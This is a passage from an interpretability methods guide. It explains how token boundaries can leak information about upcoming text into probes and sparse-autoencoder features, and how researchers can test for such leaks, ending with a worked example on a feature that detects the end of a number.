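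Feucht and colleagues also found evidence that models treat such groups of tokens as units. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens well past the early layers, but at the last token of a word or name that spans several tokens, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. The drop appeared in a test on 80,606 last tokens of split words from Wikipedia, and for names such as "Star Wars".

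The researchers call this *token erasure*. They suggest that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name, as if it had an additional vocabulary. They used the effect to search for entries in this vocabulary, but the resulting list is less well established than the erasure itself. In Wikipedia articles, 44.9 per cent of the sequences they recovered from Llama 2 were split words or names, compared with only 5 per cent for Llama 3, and the method missed most of the split words in both cases.

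If models do represent split words as units, a probe could overstate how far ahead they predict. Suppose a tokeniser splits "northeastern" into four tokens, and the hidden state before it contains the word as a single item. A probe could then predict all four tokens, and a researcher might report that the model predicts four tokens ahead when it has predicted one word. If the tokeniser had a single token for the word, the same behaviour would count as predicting one token. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 entries and the Llama 2 vocabulary 32,000, so this problem can distort comparisons even within a model family.

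The study tested only one token ahead, so it doesn't measure foresight. But its results are a reason to measure distance ahead in words as well as tokens, and to score tokens that complete a word separately from those that begin one.

### Planning a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a case in which a model must predict the next word before choosing the next token. In text with a fixed line width, a writer starts a new line when the next word doesn't fit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, and usually places the breaks correctly from the third line on.

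In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the current line reaches 42 with the word "called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

The researchers traced how the model reaches this prediction. It estimates how many characters the current line has and how long the earlier lines were. Some of its attention heads compare the two numbers, which activates features for the space that remains. In later layers, these features and one that promotes "aluminum" together activate a feature that raises the score of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum".

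A tokeniser leak could enter this computation at several points, but not through the two counts, which depend on characters and line breaks the model has already read. The token boundary after "called" doesn't reveal the line break either. If the tokeniser splits text at spaces and line breaks, as most do, the token ends there whether a space or a line break follows.

That leaves the word "aluminum". The same boundary can't identify it, so the model must have predicted it from the content of the text.

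Words with a capital letter are a small exception. Gurnee and colleagues mention tokens that stand for no characters, such as one that indicates that the next token starts with a capital. This is a tokeniser leak, because someone reading only the characters so far would not have that clue. But it reveals only that a capital letter follows, and "aluminum" in the example has none.

The causal tests also count against a leak. In one, the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that represents the number of characters in the line. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In another, they replaced the model's estimate of this number, and later its estimate of the remaining space, with the average values for other numbers. This changed the model's predicted probability of a line break. The input tokens stayed the same throughout, so information in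 the token boundaries can't explain the change.

These tests altered the counts but not the planned word, so the evidence that the model uses the word's length is less direct. It comes from the traced connections and from how the hidden states represent the two lengths. Gurnee and colleagues used this representation to separate places with a line break from places without one, and scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

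The study didn't control for word splitting. The researchers took the length of the next word to be the length of the next token that wasn't a line break. For a word such as "northeastern" in the Llama 2 tokeniser, this would be the two characters of ` n`, although the word needs 13 with its space. A model that considered only the first piece would often fail to break the line in time. Gurnee and colleagues say the model must have some further mechanism for such words, but they could not identify it. These words would be the best test of whether the model looks beyond a single token.

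Even without them, the model uses information about a word that comes after the line break, two tokens ahead. But it needs this information immediately, to choose between the line break and the word, so the planned word is closer to a breadcrumb than to pre-caching.

### Rhymes several words away

When a model writes verse, it may have to choose a rhyme several words before it reaches the end of the line. *Where's the Plan?* tested this by replacing a hidden state with one from a run that called for a different rhyme. If the model then switches to the other rhyme, that state influences its choice. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word of the line was effective in the early layers but much less so from about layer 30. Around the same depth, replacing the state at the line break after that word became effective instead. In layer 33, this produced the other rhyme 63 per cent of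 the time, with a confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the state at the line break had almost no effect, while the line's last word remained important. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), these models keep using that word throughout the next line. In these two models, a probe that finds the rhyme sound at the last word may be detecting only the word's own sound, not a choice about how the next line will end.

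Other experiments suggest that a planned rhyme can influence the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the rhyme features of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters altered the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling did. Changing these features did not have this effect in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. This fits the finding that the myopia gap grows with model size.

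A similar effect appears over shorter distances in question answering. When *What's the plan?* (2026) steered 23 models towards answers that begin with a consonant, the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer. As with the line break, information about the later word is immediately useful, here for choosing the article.

A tokeniser leak can't explain any of these effects. The models wrote the rhymes and answers themselves, so the tokeniser had no later text to use when it split the prompt. Splitting the rhyme word into several tokens would change how many tokens ahead it is, but whole words would still come in between.

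## How to test whether a feature comes from the tokeniser

Unlike the rhyme experiments, most interpretability research uses existing text, so researchers have to rule out the leak. It makes sense to start with tests that need only the model's predictions and leave interventions on the hidden states for last.

### Predicting from the text alone

A probe's score suggests a leak only if it exceeds the text-only baseline. That baseline is 50 per cent for coin flips, but researchers have to estimate it for real text. They can use the model itself to do this if they remove the effect of the last token boundary.

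Phan and colleagues give a method for longest-match encoding. It goes back to the last token in the prompt whose boundary leaks nothing. If c stands for the characters after that token, the probability that x comes next is

P(x | text so far) = P(c, then x) / P(c),

where both probabilities on the right are conditional on the tokens up to that boundary. To calculate the probability of a string, the method adds up the results of two steps:

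- *Branch*: find every token in the vocabulary that begins with the whole string, and add up the probabilities of these tokens.
- *Pass*: take the first token that the tokeniser would cut from the string, and multiply its probability by the probability of the remaining characters after it. To find the latter, repeat both steps on the remaining characters.

If the string is itself a single token, Branch covers every case and there is no Pass step.

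In their example, the string is "bee" and `beer` is the only token that begins with it, so Branch gives the probability of `beer`. The text could also be "been" or "beep", which this tokeniser would start with the token `b`, so Pass multiplies the probability of `b` by the probability that "ee" follows.

For a coin-flip text that begins with "A", the model gives B a probability of 1 after the token `A`. To recover the fair odds, one needs the probabilities of "A" and "AA". The tokens `AA` and `A` both begin with "A", and each has a probability of 0.25. Only `AA` begins with "AA". The probability that the next letter is another A is therefore

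0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

For "AB", Branch finds no token, and Pass gives 0.25 × 1, so the probability of a B is also 0.5. The correction works because it also counts the texts that begin with the token `AA`.

BPE needs a different search. In their follow-up, Phan and colleagues add up the probabilities of all standard token sequences that spell the text so far, including those whose last token extends beyond it. In one example, the prompt "yummy" has three such sequences, but the usual method uses only `yum`, `my`. Vieira and colleagues also count non-standard sequences. With both kinds included, GPT-2 has 36,608 sequences for "Hello, worl", so they keep only the most probable groups at each step. The error levelled off at about eight groups.

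Hayase and colleagues discard most possibilities early by checking neighbouring pairs of tokens. They compared the cost of the exact methods on random 100-character extracts:

| Method | Tokens the model has to process |
|---|---|
| Usual tokenisation, no correction | 23.51 |
| All possible sequences (Vieira and colleagues) | 2.12 × 10³⁰ |
| Follow-up by Phan and colleagues | 72.99 |
| The same, reusing earlier computation | 25.61 |
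| Hayase and colleagues | 24.24 |

The correction makes the model's predictions only slightly less accurate. OLMo2-1B's loss on English text was 0.87 bits per character with the correction and 0.85 when the model predicted whole tokens from a normal boundary.

A simpler remedy called *token healing* deletes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate a new one that begins with the deleted characters. With it, OLMo2-1B predicted 71.6 per cent of next characters correctly, about ten percentage points fewer than with the exact method. Token healing fails, for example, on "Hello, worl", where the last token is `l`. GPT-2 replaces it with another `l` because the unusual token ` wor` remains in the prompt. Token healing also doesn't readily give the probability of a particular character, so it makes a poor baseline.

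The difference between a model's corrected and uncorrected predictions shows how much the last boundary affects its output. A probe that beats the corrected prediction may be using a leak, or it may be picking up information that the model has but doesn't use for its output. For properties of text further ahead, a researcher can sample many continuations and count how often the property holds. Only the first token of each sample needs the correction, because the model generates every later boundary itself.

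### Predicting from the token alone

The next comparison is with a table of how often the property holds after each token in the vocabulary. If a probe on a middle layer does no better than this table, it gives no evidence that the layer encodes anything beyond the identity of the last token. For rare tokens, it helps to train the same probe on the input embeddings, since similar tokens have similar vectors.

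With BPE, how much the last token boundary reveals about the upcoming text also depends on the earlier text. A table for single tokens can therefore underestimate the leak, so a second table for pairs of tokens is worth adding.

A token's identity includes both its letters and its boundary. To separate them, the researcher can build another table from the last few characters, ignoring the tokens. This table has to use every position in the text, not just the ends of tokens, or it would include part of the leak it is supposed to exclude. In the coin-flip text, a table built only at token ends would give B a probability of 75 per cent after the letter A, because half the tokens that end in A are the lone `A`.

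A quick check for sparse autoencoder features is to measure how much of a feature's activation falls on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured the share that came from the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this share was more than half for 30 to 78 per cent of the top-ranked features. Such a feature needs a closer look, but the share alone can't show whether the cause is a leak or an ordinary response to a word such as "the".

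*Control tasks* test for memorisation rather than leaks. Hewitt and Liang's control gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. A probe that relies on a leak can pass this control, because a rule such as "a short number token means that no digit follows" needs no memorising.

### Keeping the last token fixed

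If the last token is always the same, its identity can't explain why a feature is active in one place and not in another. A researcher could collect sentences in which `ron` follows ` mat` and others in which a new word does. The text before ` mat` has to differ too, because a left-to-right model produces the same hidden state whenever the tokens so far are the same.

If a probe can still tell the two groups apart, the model has used the earlier text. But it may have combined that text with a leak, because a leak's effect can vary with the context even when the last token stays the same. If the probe fails, the feature may reflect only the token, although a weak probe or a small sample could also explain the failure.

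One can also keep only the last token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, did this with a public sparse autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found that about 76 per cent of its features responded to at least one token presented without context. A longer post about the same method, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, describes a more gradual version that finds the smallest number of final tokens that brings a feature to within 90 per cent of its maximum activation. A feature that needs only one token is probably about that token, whatever its examples in longer texts seem to have in common.

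### Removing the token before looking for features

Dooms and Wilhelm tried to stop sparse autoencoders from using so many features for single tokens. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the features in the autoencoders they examined mainly reconstruct common tokens, and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so an autoencoder reduces its error most by learning the frequent ones.

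Their remedy is a *per-token bias*, a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The autoencoder adds the last token's vector to its reconstruction:

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + v(t),

where t is the last token and v(t) its vector in the table. Each vector starts as the activation that the model produces for the token without context, and training then adjusts it. The features no longer have to supply this part of the reconstruction and can represent what the context adds.

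On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the new autoencoders matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25 per cent fewer active features. Fewer than 5 per cent of their features responded to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each autoencoder, without knowing which one they came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. Among autoencoders with a fixed number of active features, the average score was 1.7 for the ordinary version and 3.0 for the new one. They call these scores preliminary because the sample was small.

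The method also helped in Pythia 1.4B, a larger model. Replacing activations with their reconstructions increases the model's loss, and the table reduced this increase by 41 per cent in layer 12, 32 per cent in layer 16 and 22 per cent in layer 20. These figures are rough because the autoencoders had little training. But the smaller gain in later layers is consistent with an objection raised in the post, that the last token may matter less in deeper layers and larger models. However, the post reports that the token's own direction remains prominent even in late layers of Gemma 2B. It also reports that 10 to 50 per cent of the features never became active in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2.

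The table has two weaknesses as a test for tokeniser leaks. The features still receive the full activation, so training discourages single-token features but doesn't rule them out. The table also gives a token the same vector in every context. The base64 digit feature fires on `8` in base64 but not in ordinary prose, so it would probably remain, even though its effect on the output seems to come from the tokeniser. If a feature disappears when the table is added, the last token probably explained it, but the tokeniser could still be responsible for a feature that remains.

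### Cutting the same text differently

A more direct test keeps the same letters but moves the token boundaries. For the hypothetical `th` feature, the researcher could end a prompt with a separate ` th` token where only "the" makes sense. If the feature still lowers the scores of tokens that begin with "e", the sentence's content can't be the reason.

Phan and colleagues object to evaluating models on encodings of a text that the tokeniser would not produce. These invalid encodings never appear in training, so models may not work as expected on them. A feature could therefore change simply because the input is unfamiliar.

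Zheng and colleagues' benchmark results weaken this objection. In a further test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words that had been tokenised in unusual ways. The base model succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0 per cent. But they could tell an unusually tokenised word from a misspelt one only 48.2 and 55.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. So the models recognise the word but seem to treat it as misspelt.

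Models learn to write fluently after such input during instruction tuning, in particular from the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model without these markers, the share of correctly spelt words in its output fell from 79 to 7 per cent. A researcher who only reads hidden states may not need an instruction-tuned model, since the base model recognised the words almost as well.

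The results for English don't carry over to every language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages. These are the average losses relative to each model's usual score:

| Model | Random cuts | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
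| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into many pieces, and generally grew as the cuts became finer. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that fine-tuning on varied tokenisations made models more robust, even when all the training text was English. But fine-tuning would change the model whose feature the researcher is testing.

The test therefore works best when the researcher moves a single boundary, in English if possible. As a control, the researcher can make an equally unusual cut in a nearby word, or add a real misspelling. If the feature changes just as much in these cases, it is reacting to strange input. The best evidence for a leak is a specific error in which the feature responds as if the tokeniser had placed the new boundary.

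The objection also doesn't apply to tests where the tokens up to the hidden state are the standard tokenisation of their own text. The model could have seen such a sequence in training, even if the next token makes the whole sequence invalid.

### Using a different tokeniser

Comparing models with different tokenisers avoids strange inputs. A feature that depends on how Llama 3.1 groups digits should not work the same way in Mistral, which gives every digit its own token. But the models also differ in their training data and architecture, and their features rarely correspond exactly.

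*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for matches between GPT-2 and Gemma features that respond to one word. It compared automatically written descriptions of the features, not their effects, and found a close counterpart for only 24 per cent of the GPT-2 features.

A comparison between two models also depends on their autoencoders. By one measure, single-token features were 46 times as common in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B as in one from a different family for Llama 3.1 8B. Cho and colleagues attribute part of this gap to a conversion step that changed the activations of the Llama features. A feature may therefore be missing from the second model for reasons unrelated to the tokeniser.

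Comparing predictions of the next character is safer, and the correction by Hayase and colleagues makes this possible for models with different vocabularies. Probes with the same labels also work if both models read text cut at the same character. The cleanest comparison is between small models trained on the same data, as in the experiment that varied the tokenisation of questions and answers separately. A byte-level model can serve as a control only if its boundaries don't depend on later bytes, which rules out Bolmo.

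### Changing the feature

Removing a feature shows whether the model uses it, but a feature that follows the tokeniser can pass this test too.

Cho and colleagues removed single-token features from 208 layers across seven combinations of a model and a set of autoencoders. In 178 layers, this significantly lowered the model's score for the feature's own token. The effect was particularly strong for numbers and digits, where the score fell by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for ordinary nouns. These features do little more than identify a token, but they still have clear causal effects.

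A failed intervention is hard to interpret too. With the Llama autoencoders, the affected token's rank among the model's predictions soon recovered to within a factor of two of its original value in 96 to 98 per cent of cases. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that other parts of the model can replace the missing feature. But the damage lasted with two other kinds of autoencoder on Gemma models, so the result of an intervention can depend on how the autoencoder was trained.

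### An example: "this feature knows that a number is about to end"

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in Llama 3.1 that fires on the last token of most numbers, and describes it that way. As in base64, a token with one or two digits always ends a run of digits in this tokeniser, while a three-digit token doesn't show whether another digit follows. The feature could therefore just be firing on one- and two-digit tokens.

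The researcher first has to define the end of a number. In "1,995", the first run of digits ends after the "1", but the number continues. The simplest solution is to leave out numbers with commas or decimal points at first, so that a number ends when the next character is not a digit.

Take an invented sample of 100 numbers, of which 40 have two digits, 20 have three and 40 have four. The tokeniser turns them into 140 tokens. The researcher then cuts the text after each of the 300 digits and tokenises every prompt separately, so that the tokeniser has no access to later digits. Three simple rules for predicting whether the number ends would give these results:

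| Rule | At the 140 token ends | At the 300 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Always "it ends" | 71% | 33% |
| "It ends" after a one- or two-digit token | 86% | 40% |
| Best guess from the number of digits so far | 57% | 80% |

A feature that follows the second rule seems highly accurate on the tokenised corpus, but its accuracy drops by more than half when the tokeniser can't use the later digits. The third rule does badly at token ends because the tokeniser used later digits to decide where tokens end. Each prompt is a normal input for the model because it has its standard tokenisation.

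In real text, the words before a number also help predict whether it will continue, so the researcher needs a better baseline than the number of digits. After "In 19", the only standard possibilities are the token `19` and the ten tokens from `190` to `199`. The probability that another digit follows is therefore the combined probability of those ten tokens divided by that of all eleven. If the model gives `19` a probability of 0.01 and the other ten a combined 0.30, the text-only probability that the number continues is 97 per cent. A feature that signals the end of the number here is responding to the token rather than the text.

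The most useful test cases share a three-digit token, such as `199` in "In 1995" and in "a crowd of 199 people". The token boundary after `199` doesn't reveal whether the number has ended, so any difference in the feature's activation on that token must come from the earlier text. If the feature is reliably stronger in the second case, the model is using that text to predict where the number ends. If it is equally strong in both, the feature fails to detect the number's end when the tokeniser doesn't reveal it.

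Researchers can also regroup the digits of a number. The standard tokens for "1995" are `199` and `5`, so a feature for short tokens and a feature for the end of a number would both fire on `5`. If the researcher supplies `1` and `995` instead, the short-token feature should fire on `1` and the end-of-number feature on `995`. This grouping, which counts digits from the right, is unusual, but Llama 3.1 can evidently read it. Zheng and colleagues found that grouping digits from the right raised the model's accuracy on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Splitting a nearby word in an unusual place would show whether the feature reacts to strange tokens in general.

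A probe on Mistral could then show whether the end of a number is readable in a model whose digit tokens leak nothing. The researcher should run it on the same 300 prompts and compare its score with Mistral's own text-only baseline. If the probe beats that baseline, models can represent the end of a number without help from the tokeniser, but that doesn't show that the Llama feature does so.

Finally, the researcher can remove the feature and see whether digits become more probable as the next token. This should happen after `84` under either explanation, but after `199` in "a crowd of 199" it should happen only if the feature uses the earlier text.

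The feature may fire both on every short number token and on three-digit tokens where the text suggests that the number is complete. In that case the original description is partly right, but "the next character is probably not a digit" would be more accurate, with separate scores for short and three-digit tokens.
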